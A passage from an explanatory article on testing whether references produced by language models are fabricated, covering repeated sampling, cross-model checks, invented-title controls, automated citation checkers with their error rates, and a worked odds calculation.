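|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | Dependence on the wording | Barely; mostly on multiple-choice questions |
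| Ask separately for details | Reconstruction from the title | Yes for authors; other details are a proposal |
| Ask about invented titles | A tendency to agree about nothing | Yes, with titles that models had invented; purpose-made controls are a proposal |
| Ask another developer's model | A bias peculiar to one model | Yes |
| Turn web search off and on | Web pages that merely cite the work | Each setting separately; the comparison is a proposal |
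| Count variants | Reconstruction, or a copied source | Yes in published papers; for a model's samples it is mostly a proposal |
| Look for older traces | An origin before the model | Yes, for a few published ghosts |

### Rewording the request

When ten sessions receive the same request, the wording may lead them all to the same title. A user can test this by rewording the request, placing it after unrelated text, or asking for the standard textbooks in the field, and then checking whether the title still comes up.

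Ganesh and colleagues offer a way to score the result. For a question *x*, they define self-consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer:

$$SC_x = 1 - \Pr\left[G(p_i(x)) \neq G(p_j(x))\right]$$

In their main results, an answer counts as independent of the prompt if this chance is at least 0.8. If nine of ten wordings lead to one title and the tenth leads to another, 36 of the 45 pairs of wordings agree, which gives exactly 0.8. With two exceptions, the chance would be at most 0.64.

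The test works on guesses but not on falsehoods that a model has learned. GPT-NeoX-20B changed its answer under at least one prompt on 52.3% of the medical questions in Med-HALT, but on only 22.9% of the questions about popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 20%, so it must have given the same wrong answer under every prompt on more than half of those questions.

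Rewording the request can also make a real work look fabricated, because a model may recall a little-known paper under one wording and not under another. The test fails if the new request keeps the words that cause the agreement. However a user asks who wrote "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", the first four words of the title still point to Hillier and Lieberman.

### Asking for details that the title does not suggest

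In a case like that, it is better to ask for details that the title does not help the model guess, such as the publisher, the page numbers or a specific finding. Each question needs a new session, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

Agrawal and colleagues asked a model in separate sessions who wrote a paper. In one of their examples, the model repeatedly said yes when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. But it credited the paper to Mark Braverman and three others in one session and to Ran Gelles and two others in another, with no name in common.

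Authors are a poor detail to ask about when a famous title reveals them. The year is also a poor choice because few years are plausible. If four are equally likely, two sessions in which the model guesses will agree a quarter of the time, whereas two guesses at a starting page would hardly ever match. Asking about more than one detail also helps, since a model can get one part of a reference right and invent another.

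Samples would disagree about the journal for many real papers, because GPT-4.1 reliably recalled the journal only for highly cited ones. Such disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a less famous paper is fabricated.

A nonexistent paper could also pass. A model that has memorised the Van der Geer reference will answer 163 every time it is asked for the volume. Stable answers to such questions suggest that the reference is grounded in some text, but that text may be a publisher's formatting instructions.

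Asking what the paper found might reveal such a case, because a nonexistent paper has no findings for other texts to describe. The papers that cite the Van der Geer article in their text attach it to unrelated statements, so a model trained on them would have no consistent result to repeat.

### Invented titles as controls

Three matching answers are strong evidence only if the model seldom gives matching answers about works that do not exist. A user can measure this by inventing titles similar to the one in doubt and asking about them in the same way. For the operations research book, the user could add a plausible phrase to the title of each of several other famous textbooks, check that nobody has published a book under the new title, and ask for its authors in three sessions. The user also needs to test some real titles of similar fame to see how often the model's answers match when there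 is a right answer.

In the sample that Agrawal and colleagues printed, complete agreement had a likelihood ratio of 19. But only some of the fabricated titles in it had a famous counterpart. Suppose GPT-4's answers agreed completely for 8 of 20 controls modelled on famous textbooks, and for 19 of 30 real titles as before. The likelihood ratio for such titles would then be (19/30)/(8/20), or about 1.6.

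A small set of controls leaves a lot of uncertainty. One match in 30 controls is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 controls with no matches.

The controls may also differ from the suspect title in ways that affect the model's answers. The "Turquoise Submarine" example suggests that replacing one word can be enough to stop a model from recognising a title. If a newer model declines to answer about the controls but answers about the suspect title, that is some evidence that the title, or something very close to it, was in its training text.

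### A model from another developer

The evidence for this test comes mainly from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which found that when several models gave the same title, it usually matched a real work. For the test, the user gives the other model the original request in a new session, without mentioning the first model's answer. Asking "Does this book exist?" encourages the model to say yes, and asking who wrote it supplies the words that may have misled the first model.

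If the other model does not name the work, that is weaker evidence than a match. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was compared with another model, only 9% to 13% of the titles that either gave came from both, so Haiku must have omitted many real titles that the others supplied. Two Llama 4 models overlapped by 31%, more than most pairs from different developers but much less than the 54% for the two small GPT-5 models. Being from the same family is therefore only a rough guide to how much two models share.

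This test cannot detect a cause that both developers' models share, such as a famous textbook that leads both to name the same authors.

### Web search off and on

A model can draw on its training and the prompt, and with search on it can also use the pages it retrieves. If a title appears only when search is on, the model probably took it from a page that the user can open. If it appears only when search is off, the model may have reconstructed it or learned it from text the search did not find.

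If the title appears in both settings, the user still has to look at the page. Tay saw ChatGPT accept a nonexistent paper because another article's web page cited it. Ten sessions that retrieve the same page will also tend to agree on whatever is on it, so ten matching answers with search on may be no better than one, unless the sessions used different pages.

### Counting variants and dating traces

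Pam (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, reposts an account by Ben Williamson, a supposed author of "Education governance and datafication". In December 2025 Williamson, a journal editor, found the title in the reference list of a submitted manuscript. It was cited as an article by Williamson alone in the *European Educational Research Journal* (2021, pp. 279–296). A web search then turned up a version attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva in *Education and Information Technologies* (2022, pp. 3515–3531).

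The two versions share only the title and Williamson's name. Reconstruction would produce this pattern, because the topic suggests a title and a well-known name, while the other details can differ each time. Simple copying would usually have preserved the page numbers, just as 16 papers preserved the wrong title of the AugMix paper.

A user could ask the model for the full reference twenty times with search off and compare each part of it across the answers. If the title and first author stayed the same but the journal and pages varied, that would suggest the model was reconstructing the reference. If an arbitrary detail such as the page range never changed, the model would more likely have memorised it from a text.

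Neither pattern is conclusive. People who copy a reference sometimes alter it, and a model may assign a high probability to one set of page numbers that was not in its training data. Exact copies are common among authors too. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of those who answered the question said they paste reference records without checking them.

If only the title of a reference is wrong, a technical fault of the kind that Data School found is more likely than invention, because someone who invents a paper is unlikely to give it the exact volume and page numbers of a real one by the same authors.

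Two commercial indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, make variants easier to count. Tay notes that both let users search for cited references that match nothing in the index, through little-known features called Cited Reference Search (Web of Science) and Secondary documents (Scopus).

Those searches may also find a reliably dated citation from before the model's release. If so, the samples may agree because the training text contained the reference, but the citation would not show that the work exists. Finding no trace of the reference from before the release is weak evidence that the model invented it, because developers seldom publish their training text and much of it may no longer be online.

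### Looking up the work

These tests all check where an answer came from, and a nonexistent work could pass all of them. The Van der Geer article might pass them if models from several developers had memorised the reference from the same papers, but anyone who looked for the article itself would not find it.

Finding the cited work on a publisher's page proves that it exists, however many samples agreed or disagreed. Failing to find it is less conclusive, and automated checkers often miss works that exist.

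*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a result from the first version of the same preprint, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The software that read the reference lists from PDF files often captured extra text after a DOI, the permanent identifier of a document, so lookups of valid DOIs failed. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

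For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, searched for them on four services, never treated a failed search as proof that a work did not exist, and settled the remaining cases by hand. None of the 939 citations that the first version called phantoms was fabricated. The new audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%, so the original rate was about 120 times too high.

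Automated checks can miss fabrications as well. Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of these had the real work's identifier, so a check that only followed the identifier would have passed them. Software that compared the authors' names flagged only two of the nine.

Comparing authors worked much better in *Hallucination Detector* (2026). Its tool flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS 2025 papers, mostly because the authors did not match. The six it missed each resembled a single real paper in both title and authors. Samples probably agree most often on fabrications like these. A loose search for the invented operations research book would find Hillier and Lieberman's real one and might count it as a match. The resemblance to a real work that makes the samples agree can therefore also mislead the checker,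 so someone has to compare the full titles.

Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, describes a checker that uses several stages to reduce both kinds of error:

1. Software compares the reference with five databases. It flags the reference if no record matches, if fewer than 60% of the authors match (when there are at least three), or if an identifier or web address is broken or leads to a different work.
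2. A language model searches the web for each flagged reference. It has to find a page dedicated to the work, and a mention in another paper's reference list does not count.
3. If the model finds such a page, the software compares the reference with the details given there.

The verdict is that fabrication is likely, unlikely or uncertain. The rule about dedicated pages guards against the mistake ChatGPT made in Tay's test.

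Russinovich and colleagues ran the tool on accepted papers from four AI and security conferences. They counted only citations with nonexistent works or substantially wrong author lists, and ignored differences in year or venue. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely cases. Scanning one whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

The tool can still misclassify real works. Its sample output labels a 2024 reference to "Llama guard" by "M. A. Research" a likely fabrication. But Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and "M. A. Research" is presumably "Meta AI Research" misread as a person's name. According to the documentation, GPT-4o may also invent identifiers when it extracts references, so the checker itself could introduce fabricated details.

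Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested RefChecker and four other tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. The last two columns follow from their counts:

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | A flag multiplies the odds of a problem by | A pass divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 | 16 |
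| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A pass from RefChecker was fairly reassuring, but a flag from any of the tools was weak evidence of a problem, and HalRef did no better than chance. These figures are rough because one document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, and "problem" covers wrong titles and faulty identifiers as well as fabrications. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to misread PDFs, incomplete databases and trouble setting up the software. Strict matching may also contribute, since RefChecker's sample output lists "Minh-Thang Luong" in place of "Thang Luong" as an error.

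False alarms matter most when fabrications are rare. At the rate İlter found, 10,000 references would contain about 14 fabrications, and a checker that flagged half of all real references would raise about 5,000 false alarms. The Decoder reports better results for CiteAudit, which caught all 467 fabrications in a test and flagged 100 of 2,889 genuine references. GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of the fabrications and flagged 1,380 genuine references. Even CiteAudit's rate would produce about 350 false alarms among the 10,000. A flag is more likely to be correct for references straight from a model, where a third or more may be fabricated.

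Careful auditors use software only to flag citations that may be fabricated. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) extracted nearly 742,000 citations from the papers of six conferences, used software to flag possible fabrications, and checked each one by hand. It treats its total as a lower limit because the software may have missed others.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that repeated agreement has left the odds at 10 to 1 that a reference is real, the ceiling in the earlier example, and that the only alternative is a fabrication with one dominant wording. The user now puts the same request to a model from another developer. Assume that this model names the same work with probability 0.6 if the work is real and 0.096 if it is a shared fabrication. If it does name the work, the odds become

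$$\frac{10}{1} \times \frac{0.6}{0.096} = \frac{62.5}{1}$$

and the probability that the work is real rises from 0.909 to 62.5/63.5, or about 0.984. If it does not, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.904 and fall to about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 0.82.

The 0.096 is the overlap Tan and colleagues found between the repeated errors of one pair of models on quiz questions, and it may be wrong for references. The second model could answer some quiz questions correctly, but an invented book has no correct author. Tan and colleagues also counted only errors the second model made consistently, while a single matching answer is enough in this example. Finally, their figure is an average over all the first model's repeated errors. Fabrications that closely resemble a famous work probably recur across models more often than that, and those with arbitrary details less often.

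The result depends heavily on this figure:

| Chance that the other model names the same fabrication | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the work is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 300 to 1 | 0.997 |
| 0.096 | 6.25 | 62.5 to 1 | 0.984 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 20 to 1 | 0.952 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |

In the last row, the other model is as likely to repeat the fabrication as to name a real work, so its agreement isn't evidence either way. To help choose between the rows, a user could invent some titles as a control and ask both models who wrote them. If the models often gave the same authors, the lower rows would be more realistic.

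The 0.6 is also an assumption, and it may be too high for a request that many real works could satisfy.

Suppose the user now searches a database that misses one real work in ten and never lists an invented one. If the search doesn't find the work, the odds that it is real fall from 62.5:1 to 6.25:1, a probability of 0.86. Searching another database helps only if it has different gaps. According to Tay, until a recent update OpenAlex included only works it could match to Crossref records, so a work missing from Crossref would have been missing from OpenAlex too.

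If the reference gives a journal, volume and page numbers, the journal's own table of contents is a better place to look. Suppose it omits one real article in a thousand. If the article is not listed there, the odds that it exists fall from 62.5 to 1 to about 0.06 to 1, a probability of about 6%.
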